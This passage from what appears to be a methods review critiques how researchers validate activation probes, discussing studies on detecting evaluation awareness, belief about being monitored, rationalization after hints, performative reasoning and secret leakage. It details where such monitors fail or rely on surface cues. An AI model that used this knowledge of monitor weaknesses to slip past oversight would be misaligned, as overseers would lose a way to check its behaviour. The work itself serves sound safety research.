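| What the probe predicts | Constant guess (%) | Best baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Gain over best baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
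| Whether the answer will be correct | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The same, for obscure older facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Whether the question concerns later events | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| The same, for questions about later events only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

On obscure facts, the probe beat a constant guess by almost 14 points, and the eight simple features beat the probe by 2.5 points. With only 153 questions, that 2.5-point difference isn't evidence that the activations contain less information than the features about whether the model knows the answer. But the probe's lead over a constant guess is no reason to think they contain more.

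The probe for refusals kept a clear margin over the prompt-only classifier. All 147 refusals were to questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions named a year, so a classifier could do fairly well by looking for recent dates. Restricting the comparison to questions about later events made that cue much less useful, and the probe's advantage grew to 9.6 points, more than four times the standard deviation between folds. The advantage varied by model, however. Across all wrong answers and refusals, it was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds.

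The probe's accuracy is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four classifiers, so the probe's expected gain over the baseline is slightly above zero even without a signal. Kazei ran the comparison on shuffled labels and concluded that gains of about one point should not count as evidence. The questions also came from 21 template files, so near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not test it with grouped folds. Kazei also says the baselines are probably a lower bound on what a general text classifier could achieve.

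### A baseline built from the model's output

Suppose a physics problem gives an object's mass and speed, asks for its kinetic energy, and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Changing the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres should make no difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly each time, but the log-probability it assigned to that answer fell by 1.03, so the probability fell by almost two thirds.

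Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, built 155 families of such problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. They used a computer algebra system to check that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer was at least 0.5 lower on any other version than on the first. They then trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether a family was sensitive. On 135 families, 70 of them sensitive, the probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for word counts.

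The probe beat the text classifier by 0.11. The researchers also fitted a classifier to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a single number that is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. This classifier reached 0.727, only 0.033 below the probe. To test whether this difference was reliable, they resampled the families 10,000 times and scored the probe and the entropy classifier on each sample. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, so taking the difference within each sample cancels much of that effect. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, which includes zero.

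The 135 families are too few to establish Mishra, Sharma and Kumar's claim that the probe performs on par with the entropy baseline. The interval is consistent with equal performance, but also with a probe advantage of 0.14, which would be large. The probe's score also comes from the best of 28 layers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust the interval for that choice.

Computing the entropy baseline requires running the model, so it is not a prompt-only baseline. It tests whether a monitor needs access to the activations or could use the output probabilities instead. A tie between the probe and this baseline would mean that the probe adds little to what the model's output already reveals, not that the signal is on the surface of the prompt. Here the word counts did noticeably worse than either the probe or the entropy baseline.

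Surface cues may still have helped the probe. In 71% of cases, a held-out family shared a cluster of similar templates with families in the training set. Misleading numbers close to the correct answer tend to cause the largest drops in confidence. The probe's most confident mistakes were on problems that followed the template of a sensitive family but lacked such a number. The researchers infer that the probe detects the type of template well but is poor at detecting how close the misleading number is to the correct answer.

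### Why a tie doesn't identify the cue

Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. Suppose a text baseline and a probe both have an AUROC of 0.80. If the probe detects only what the words reveal, adding its score to the baseline does not improve the AUROC. If the two scores are independent within each class and follow normal distributions with equal spread, combining them raises the AUROC to 0.88. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to fit a model that combines both scores. In the physics study, adding the activations to a model built from nine other measurements raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for that gain, −0.001 to +0.137, just included zero.

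A tie between a probe and a prompt-only classifier is especially uninformative when both score near the maximum. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies above 98% for probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones, with each class taken from a different dataset. On the same splits, a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word occurs in the two classes, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. When the words alone nearly determine the label, even a probe that detected harmful intent could score only slightly higher.

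To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified at most 17% of them as malicious. The probes therefore relied heavily on phrasing, not only on words like "bomb". The tie with naive Bayes couldn't have shown this, since a classifier based on word counts can use "bomb" and "how to make" equally well.

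The experiment shows what these probes learned from these datasets, but the activations may still contain information about harm. A linear probe uses whatever separates its training classes most easily, and here phrasing was enough to separate them. Tsatsos's probes had an advantage over text-only classifiers because their training prompts contained the same alarming words in both classes.

### Deleting the suspected cue

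A simpler intervention is to delete the words that might reveal the label. In one informal audit, a researcher had trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. A single tag in the prompt, which identified the user as on the free tier, set the condition. Deleting the tag reduced the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length reduced it only to 0.88.

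Deleting a random span is a useful control because removing any text changes the activations and could disrupt the probe. The result shows that the tag mattered much more than an arbitrary piece of the prompt. It doesn't show, as the auditor concluded, that the probe detected the tag and not the model's belief. If the tag was the only difference between the two conditions, deleting it made the prompts identical, and no classifier can separate identical prompts. A probe that detected a real belief would also have scored 0.50, since the model could form that belief only by reading the tag. It would be more informative to tell the model about the monitoring in other words and see whether the same probe, without refitting, still detects it.

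Deleting words can also create new cues. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. They interpret this as strong reliance on surface cues. But a probe that has lost its only cue should score about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe ranks 90% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give 0.90. Something in the edited prompts therefore still separated the classes. The deletion could be responsible if it changed malicious prompts more than benign ones. A first check would be to delete the same number of random words from each prompt.

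### Regressing out a confound that is also the label

When a researcher can't edit the prompts, it may be possible to remove a confound from the activations, as Di Cicco did with prompt length. This method, called residualising, extends to a list of suspected confounds f. The researcher keeps the part of the activation h that a linear regression on f can't explain:

r = h − (a + Bf)

Here a is a vector of constants and B a matrix of fitted coefficients. A new probe then gets r as its input.

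In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents different types of reasoning differently. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation of some observations). A probe at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers regressed out the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%). They conclude that format explains all of the separation between reasoning types.

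The drop to chance can't support that conclusion, because every deductive problem came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the benchmark and the label carry the same information. An ordinary regression that includes an indicator for each benchmark leaves residuals that average zero within each benchmark, and so within each type of reasoning. A logistic regression fitted to such residuals has the lowest error when all its weights are zero and it makes the same guess for every problem. This would happen even if the model represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly. The researchers used ridge regression, which preserves a little of the difference between the benchmarks' averages, but the result is still close to chance by construction.

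A milder form of the problem occurs whenever the confound is correlated with the label. Suppose the label and the confound each take two equally common values, and an activation encodes the label but not the confound. If their correlation is ρ, residualising multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − ρ², and everything it removes is real signal.

| Examples in which the confound matches the label | Correlation | Real difference that survives |
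|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

Before residualising, a researcher should check how well the confounds alone predict the label. If they predict it almost perfectly, a drop in the probe's performance to chance will be uninformative.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the benchmark may remove real signal. They leave a milder version, which regresses out only the number of options and the response length, to future work. But response length isn't a feature of the prompt, because the model determines it after the activation that the probe uses. If the model plans different kinds of reasoning, regressing out length could also remove traces of the plan.

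Their reported accuracy of 33.3% for predicting the type of reasoning from the number of options also looks wrong. Only the αNLI problems have two options, so a classifier could label those as abduction and everything else as deduction, and be right on 500 of the 750 problems, or 66.7%. But the number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe remained almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four options.

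Two further experiments don't settle the matter. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They treat this as nearly chance, but if the figure covers all 750 problems, it is about five standard deviations above the chance rate of 33.3%. The matches may reflect the topics of the benchmarks as much as the reasoning. They also steered the model along the difference between types and found no significant advantage over 20 random directions, but they tested this on at most 15 problems.

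The study does establish that 100% accuracy is no evidence of separate types of reasoning when each type comes from its own benchmark. The design of the dataset is enough to show this, without any regression.

### Crossing the label with the confound

If the label and the confound always occur together, the researcher needs examples in which they don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, created such examples for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, user requests in benchmark format and test material in a casual format. For the first, another language model rewrote real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For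 the second, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

The table shows the number of prompts of each kind that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation. The first probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the second was trained on all four kinds.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
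| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe responded to the layout of a test question. Length can't explain its behaviour, because Devbunova had selected user requests with the same distribution of lengths as the benchmark questions. A formal tone can't explain it either, since the probe classified almost none of the requests rewritten in academic prose as evaluation.

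Whether this is a mistake depends on what the probe is claimed to detect. The labels record where each prompt came from, and the model has no access to that. A user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, so a model that tried to recognise tests would probably classify it as one. The opening line of a dialogue contains little that would suggest a test. We would therefore expect a probe that detected the model's own judgement of whether a prompt is a test to give the same answers as the first probe. The experiment shows that the usual training data can't separate that judgement from a reaction to layout.

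Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept is doubtful, because crossing format with purpose left another confound. All the deployment prompts began as requests in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. A probe could learn to recognise ShareGPT's topics, which would probably survive the rewriting. The second probe's perfect score on the dialogue lines also suggests this, since those lines contain so little evidence of a test. Testing the probe on a held-out second source of user requests and a held-out second source of casual test questions would show whether it had learned more than the origin of its training data.

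### Choosing between the remedies

Matching is the easiest remedy when the classes already overlap on the confound. The researcher selects examples so that the classes have the same lengths or vocabulary. This controls only the matched properties, but a text baseline can check for remaining differences. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes, yet a text baseline using character sequences still reached 0.728, so the matching had not removed every cue.

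Crossing works without any overlap in the original data, but the researcher has to create the missing combinations, and rewriting can introduce cues. The model that rewrote Devbunova's requests initially filled in answers to some of them. The first probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation with those answers present, and about 94% after they were removed.

To use span deletion, you need to suspect a particular span and compare the effect of deleting it with that of deleting random spans of the same length. Deletion is most useful when other parts of the prompt also carry the property, so that a probe for that property could still succeed. Residualising needs no new prompts, but it removes only the linear effects of the confounds, and it also removes real signal in proportion to how much that signal overlaps with them. I would use it only after confirming that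 the confounds predict the label poorly.

For types of reasoning, crossing is the most promising approach. A researcher could write one set of facts, such as a wet lawn and a sprinkler on a timer, and ask in one version what must be true and in another what best explains the evidence. Format, topic and length would then be nearly the same. The question would still differ, because the prompt has to tell the model which kind of reasoning to use, and a word-count classifier could score 100% from that sentence alone. The researcher could therefore phrase each question in many ways and test on phrasings that share no distinctive words with those in training. If the probe kept its accuracy on the new phrasings while the text baselines fell towards chance, that would be evidence, which the original 100% did not provide, that the probe relies on more than the wording those baselines detect.

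## Comparing scores before, during and after reasoning

The controls so far test what a probe could learn from the prompt. A researcher who claims that a signal arises while the model reasons also has to measure what the reasoning adds. Researchers usually fit the same kind of probe at the last prompt token, at several points in the written reasoning and at its end, then compare the scores.

### Measuring the rise

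The quantity of interest is the rise over the pre-reasoning score:

rise = AUROC (late position) − AUROC (last prompt token)

In the invented example, the score rises by 0.12, from 0.73 at the last prompt token to 0.85 at the end of reasoning. The 0.85 alone is weak evidence about the reasoning, because the last activation can still contain whatever the model computed from the prompt.

The subtraction is meaningful only if the labels, examples, train/test split and probe family stay the same, and the researcher chooses the layer and penalty by the same procedure at each position. Using one layer throughout would favour the position for which that layer works best.

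Labels can change without the researcher intending it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. They call a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept its own answer despite the hint. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Before any reasoning, their probes separated motivated responses from the other two classes with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The probes at the end of the reasoning only had to separate motivated from aligned responses, because by then the answer itself shows whether the model resisted. A rise between those two results would mix the effect of reasoning with the change of task, so they also trained pre-reasoning probes on the narrower task.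 These did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning, while the end-of-reasoning probes did better than GPT-5-nano.

The set of examples can also change between positions. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed Qwen3-8B after fixed numbers of reasoning tokens on 1,500 mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and fell at later positions. Only 566 responses were still running at 512 tokens, mostly on hard problems, and David attributes the fall to this change in the sample. Comparing only responses that reach every position avoids the problem but excludes short ones.

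David concludes from the AUROC of 0.84 that the model assesses its own success within a few tokens. But half of the problems were easy, and the model solved 85.1% of those, compared with 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor given only whether each problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77. Four tokens are also too few to contain much reasoning, so most of the signal was probably present at the end of the prompt. A probe at the last prompt token would have tested this.

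Probing at fixed fractions of the reasoning keeps every response at every position, but the researcher has to know the length of the finished reasoning to find the halfway token. If the activation reveals the token's position, which Mehrafarin and Konstas found to be possible to some degree, a probe at the halfway token can estimate the final length, and length often predicts whether an answer is right.

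The choice of position can depend on the label. In one of its early tests on grade-school mathematics, Kirin cut the text at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, and the correct number also determined the label. For later tests, Kirin chose the cut without using labels. It used the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, which was 48 tokens on a set of logic questions.

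### One probe per position or one for all

Fitting a new probe at each position tests whether the label can be decoded there along any direction, while applying one frozen probe at every position tests whether the direction it learned at one position still works at the others. If the model encodes an impending error along one direction early on and along another later, separate probes will detect it at both points, but the frozen probe will miss it at one of them. A drop in the frozen probe's score is therefore not evidence that the information is gone.

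Probes trained separately at each point can succeed for different reasons. The probe at the prompt might detect difficulty and the one at the end might detect a stated conclusion, but a graph of their scores would still look like one signal growing stronger. If a frozen probe, trained at one point and applied at the others without retraining, keeps its score, that is evidence that the signal is the same.

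Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a third design in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained an attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average of the activations so far, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They trained this single probe on randomly chosen prefixes of the reasoning and applied it at every position. According to the developers' summary, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, the best attention probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for chance. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a single activation at an arbitrary point is unlikely to encode the answer consistently.

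An attention probe uses activations from the whole prefix, so a high score near the end of the reasoning doesn't show that the late activations encode the answer. The probe may be relying on activations from the first few tokens.

### When the score rises only at the end

*Why2Speak* compares probe scores at different points in the reasoning of an agent, Qwen3-8B, that reads part of a group conversation, reasons about it, and then either intervenes or stays silent. The researchers used linear probes to predict this decision and chose the layer using only the training data. Many of the silent moments came from different source material than the interventions, so the researchers ran the comparison within each type of intervention to keep the probe from just telling the sources apart.

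| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts from the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activation before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activation at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activation at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probes did little better than a classifier that counted words in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the decision forms late and not gradually. The result counts against the idea that the model decided in advance and then wrote a justification. The same method did detect an early decision in a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.997 at the prompt.

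The 0.976 score is much harder to interpret, because the end of the reasoning may state the decision. If a response closes with "so I should stay silent", a classifier that counted words in the reasoning could do as well as the probe. The text baseline in *Why2Speak* used only the conversation, so the gap between 0.631 and 0.976 combines the effect of using activations instead of words with the effect of including the finished reasoning.

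The flat scores in the middle don't show that the model was undecided either. The study trained on about 137 examples (70% of 196), so a weak signal would be easy to miss. The 50% mark also falls on an arbitrary word, while the end is a comparable point in every response. Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes failed at arbitrary positions on data where their attention probe succeeded.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which option a hint in the prompt had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with the hint attributed to an expert, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. The model could access the hint through attention at any time, so a probe at one token can miss information that is still available to the model.

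Another experiment in *Why2Speak* suggests that the first half of the reasoning contained information relevant to the decision that the probe at the 50% mark barely detected. Cutting the reasoning short changes many decisions, but so does any disruption of its format. The researchers therefore compared keeping the first half with substituting neutral filler of the same length. Keeping the first half brought the decisions modestly closer to those the model made with its full reasoning.

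The researchers didn't measure the score between the 75% point and the end, so they also can't tell whether it jumped in the last sentence or climbed steadily over the last quarter. On complete conversations, rather than the short reconstructed ones used here, they found a modest signal before the reasoning that the text baseline didn't account for, so they limit their claim about the pre-reasoning score to the short conversations.

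### The final answer or the next word

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe close to the stated answer may therefore detect that information rather than a decision the model made earlier. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this difference on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, using responses in which Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly.

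They first measured how accurately a probe identified the final answer at different distances from where that answer first appeared in the conclusion. Chance accuracy was about 0.18.

| Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sixteen tokens before the answer | 0.182 |
| Four tokens before | 0.393 |
| One token before | 0.857 |
| Two tokens after | 0.389 |

Accuracy at fixed fractions of the reasoning was 0.178 at the prompt, 0.181 halfway through and 0.569 just before the answer line. This resembles the pattern in *Why2Speak*. In the finer measurement, most of the rise occurs within a few tokens of the answer.

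Han and colleagues then looked for positions where the next candidate and the final answer differ. A model often mentions a wrong candidate while working through a puzzle. At the token before the first such mention, and before the right answer had appeared anywhere in the reasoning, they fitted one probe to the candidate about to appear and another to the final answer. Guessing the next candidate is slightly easier, since it is never the right answer and a probe could learn to exclude that one. With K candidates, chance is 1/(K − 1) for the next mention and 1/K for the final answer. They measured the difference after subtracting chance from both:

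gap = [accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 0.966 for the next mention (chance 0.234) and 0.221 for the final answer (chance 0.186), a gap of about 0.70 after subtracting chance. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.575. The low accuracy on the final answer doesn't mean that the model had no information about it, although the probe did detect an artificial signal for the right answer at a tenth of full strength.

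An exploratory intervention supports this reading. Han and colleagues replaced the activation before the mention of one candidate with the activation from before the mention of another. The model then wrote the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

The pattern reversed in a further test with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where an attention probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. Its accuracy on the final answer was already 0.40 above the baseline at positions where the reasoning had not yet mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and probe all differ from those in the puzzle experiment, so Han and colleagues can't determine which difference reversed the result. On some tasks, a probe can predict the answer before the model is about to write it. Researchers have to check this for each task, and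 a score from the very end of the reasoning can't show it, because the next thing the model writes there is usually the answer.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Moving the probe away from the stated answer leaves the problem of difficulty. Even in the middle of the reasoning, a probe may be detecting which prompt the model is working on. Within-prompt AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only responses to the same prompt:

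AUROC (within prompts) = P(s⁺ > s⁻ | same prompt) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻ | same prompt)

Again, s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a positive and a negative response. In the invented example, a wrong answer counts as positive. The test set has twenty hard prompts, each with five wrong and five right responses, and twenty easy prompts, each with one wrong and nine right. Each hard prompt gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs and each easy prompt gives 1 × 9 = 9, for a total of 680 pairs.

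Suppose the end-of-reasoning probe detects only whether the prompt is hard. Its pooled AUROC is 0.74, but it gives the same score to all ten responses to a prompt, so all 680 pairs are ties and the within-prompt AUROC is 0.5. If the scores also vary randomly between responses to the same prompt, the within-prompt AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

These comparisons barely affect the pooled score because they make up only 680 of its 33,600 pairs. Ranking all 680 correctly, instead of tying them, would raise the score by only 0.01. Information about the particular response also helps to rank responses to different prompts, but a researcher can't use the pooled score to separate that help from the effect of difficulty.

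A prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect contributes no pairs, so the score describes only prompts with mixed outcomes. The score also depends on whether it is averaged over pairs or over prompts. If a probe scores 0.80 on every hard prompt and 0.50 on every easy one, the average over pairs is 0.72 and the average over prompts is 0.65.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports a large difference between the two scores for a rebuilt version of a published probe, which predicts correctness from the first few tokens of reasoning. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 and the within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The within-problem score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested. A probe aimed at differences between attempts found only a small average signal, concentrated in three problems on which the model rarely failed. David's design has only one response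 per problem, so it doesn't allow a within-problem comparison.

Kirin did find a signal within questions in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each logic question and averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 reasoning tokens, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of questions, the probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.655 after Kirin removed 15 answers that had stated a conclusion in an unexpected format.

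A word-count classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.611. The probe scored 0.044 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.124, which is compatible with either no advantage for the activations or a sizeable one. On a second, larger set, the text classifier scored 0.759 and the probe scored 0.709.

Within-prompt AUROC rules out cues in the prompt, but responses to the same prompt can differ in more than correctness. In 78% of the pairs in Kirin's second set, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe scored 0.76 on those pairs and 0.52 on the rest. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer quickly, which usually meant a mistake on these questions. Kirin checked this only after seeing the main result. On grade-school mathematics, the within-question score was 0.53, with an interval that included chance.

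### A baseline that reads the reasoning

Rerunning the model on the prompt and the reasoning up to a given token would reproduce the activation at that token, apart from rounding. A probe applied late in the reasoning therefore needs a baseline that uses the same text. A prompt-only baseline is too weak because it excludes the reasoning.

Simple features of the reasoning text can predict correctness almost as well as a probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether two Qwen3 models would answer hard mathematics problems correctly. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A baseline using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for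 the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the baseline by at least 0.05, which it did not. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the activations contributed some information that these eleven features missed.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step after which the model could no longer recover from a mistake. No single probe did this more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning and always guessed a late step.

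Some studies use another language model as the text baseline, and the comparison then depends on that model's instructions. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the partial reasoning and name the answer the model had settled on, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one. On MMLU, their attention probe predicted the final answer much earlier than this monitor did. They describe the reasoning in that gap as performative, meaning that the model is already confident but writes as if it were still working out the answer. The gap shows that the answer can be decoded before the text reveals it. But it doesn't measure what only the activations contain, because a monitor allowed to solve the exam question could often have predicted the model's choice from the prompt alone.

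Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison has a similar limitation. They trained their probes on thousands of labelled responses but gave the GPT-5-nano monitor only a description of the task, which could explain part of the probes' advantage at the end of the reasoning. Either classifier could also do well without using the reasoning, by solving the question and checking the hint. This is because a model that usually answers correctly will mostly be aligned when the hint names the right option and motivated when it names a wrong one.

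A text classifier trained on the same labels and splits as the probe is a fairer baseline, but a single one can be unreliable. On Kirin's first set of questions, the fine-tuned text classifier matched the probe across questions, with an AUROC of 0.770. When Kirin labelled each response by the first answer it stated instead of the last, the same method scored 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. Only about 30 of the held-out responses were wrong, so changing a few labels could shift the score a lot. A second fine-tuned model scored 0.552 and 0.617. It is safer to train several text classifiers, including a simple one based on word counts, and compare the probe with the best of them.

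Subtracting one score from another can also hide what the reasoning adds, because a late activation may lose information about the prompt while gaining information about the response. Kirin avoided this on the second set by combining the inputs. The baseline received the activation at the last prompt token, features of the question and the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. Adding the activations from the first 48 reasoning tokens raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, with an interval for the gain of 0.008 to 0.089. The lower end of that interval depended on how the software divided the questions into folds and was above zero in 22 of 31 divisions.

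*Why2Speak* does not compare its probe with a text classifier that reads the conversation and the reasoning up to each of the four positions. If such a classifier also scored about 0.65 at the 75% mark and about 0.97 at the end, the probe's late rise could simply reflect the model writing down its decision. If the classifier still scored near 0.65 at the end, the activations would contain information about the decision that this classifier could not extract from the text.

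## When a control at chance is evidence

A control score near 0.5 supports a claim about a probe only to the extent that the score would have been higher if a rival explanation were true. Researchers can therefore judge a control before running it by working out what it would score if their claim were wrong.

### How a score near chance changes the odds

Suppose a probe at the last prompt token predicts whether a model will refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.85. The researcher claims that the probe detects something the model has computed about the request. The rival explanation is a format cue, such as a template that occurs mostly in the prompts the model refuses. By Bayes' rule, a control that scores near chance changes the odds between the two as follows:

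new odds = old odds × P(near chance | claim) / P(near chance | format cue)

If the odds between the two explanations start even, a plain shuffle leaves them even. It breaks every link to the labels, so its scores centre on 0.5 under both explanations and the likelihood ratio is 1. Running a thousand shuffles instead of a hundred doesn't change this.

A near-chance score from a prompt-only classifier can be much stronger evidence. If a format cue produced the 0.85, a classifier trained on wording and layout would usually find the cue too, and might score near chance only 5% of the time. If the claim is right and the wording reveals little about the label, it might score near chance 90% of the time. A near-chance score is then 18 times as likely if the claim is right, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 95%.

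A classifier that receives only the prompt's length is far less useful. It would miss most format cues, so it might score near chance 70% of the time even if a cue fully explained the probe's result. The ratio is then about 1.3, and the probability of the claim rises only to 56%.

These percentages are invented, but a researcher can estimate how often a baseline misses a cue. One way is to add a known cue to copies of the prompts, such as an extra line break in most of the positive ones, and check whether the classifier detects it.

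Text baselines miss strong signals in practice. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave an AI agent a secret and an instruction never to share it, then had a second agent press it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether that output would contain the secret. Raghav compared outputs only within the same scenario and round.

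For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. A commercial monitoring model that read the same conversation, with no training on these labels, scored 0.40, but a word-count classifier trained on the same labels as the probe scored 0.86. This suggests that the text did give useful warning, which the monitoring model's score alone would not have shown. The word-count score also depended on which text was counted. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC was 0.71 using the whole conversation and 0.93 using only the latest message.

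### Three kinds of control

Some controls must score 0.5 because of how the researcher built the data, so they check only the code. For example, if every prompt ends in the same token, a probe on that token's layer-0 activation must score at chance. Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning fell to chance for nearly the same reason after they regressed out the benchmark.

Other controls score 0.5 if the procedure is sound. A plain label shuffle is one of these if every step that uses the labels is repeated with the shuffled labels, and it checks those steps for leaks.

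Prompt-only classifiers, last-prompt-token probes and simple measures such as length check the interpretation of a probe result. Their construction doesn't force them to score 0.5, so a control's score near chance can be evidence against the explanation it tests, provided the control could have detected the relevant signal.

### All three in one study

*Have I Seen Enough?* uses all three kinds of control. It probes video-language models for whether a clip contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The labels come from the timestamps of that evidence, and the probe uses the last prompt token.

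| Control | AUROC | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 at the last prompt token | 0.500 | The code |
| Any measure of the clip alone, when each clip appears once in each class | 0.500 | The code |
| Labels shuffled within groups | 0.484–0.524 in eight tests, 0.578 in a ninth | The evaluation, and differences between groups |
| Elapsed time, with "not ready" clips only from before the evidence | 0.950 | The interpretation |
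| Elapsed time, with "not ready" clips from before and after it | 0.527 | The interpretation |
| Brightness, contrast and motion | 0.576–0.659 | The interpretation |

When every "not ready" clip came from before the evidence, a classifier given only elapsed time scored 0.950. Adding clips from after the evidence in the same set of videos removed most of that cue, and the classifier fell to 0.527. The probe on Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 0.919 to 0.874. Because the same classifier had detected the cue when it was present, its 0.527 is strong evidence that elapsed time is a poor explanation for the probe's 0.874.

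Brightness, contrast and motion predicted the label slightly better than chance, so the probes have to beat that baseline, not just 0.5. Across seven models, the probes scored between 0.733 and 0.905, and the weakest beat the baseline by 0.16. But these three simple statistics capture little of what a video shows, so the probes may still rely on other visual cues.

The researchers controlled for visual cues more thoroughly by crossing clips with questions. They took two questions about one video, q₁ and q₂, whose evidence appears at different times. They cut two clips, W₁ with only the evidence for q₁ and W₂ with only the evidence for q₂, and paired each clip with each question. Each clip is then "ready" for one question and "not ready" for the other. Any measure that depends only on the clip or only on the question takes the same values in both classes, so its AUROC must be 0.5.

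The probe scored 0.727 on 1,208 such sets, with a 95% interval of 0.710 to 0.745. This score is the evidence, because a probe that used only the clip, or only the question, would have scored 0.5. Brightness must also score 0.500 because of how the sets are designed, so measuring it adds nothing. The same design rules out brightness as an explanation for the 0.727.

A further calculation tests whether the probe merely adds a contribution from the clip to one from the question. Writing s(W, q) for the probe's predicted probability,

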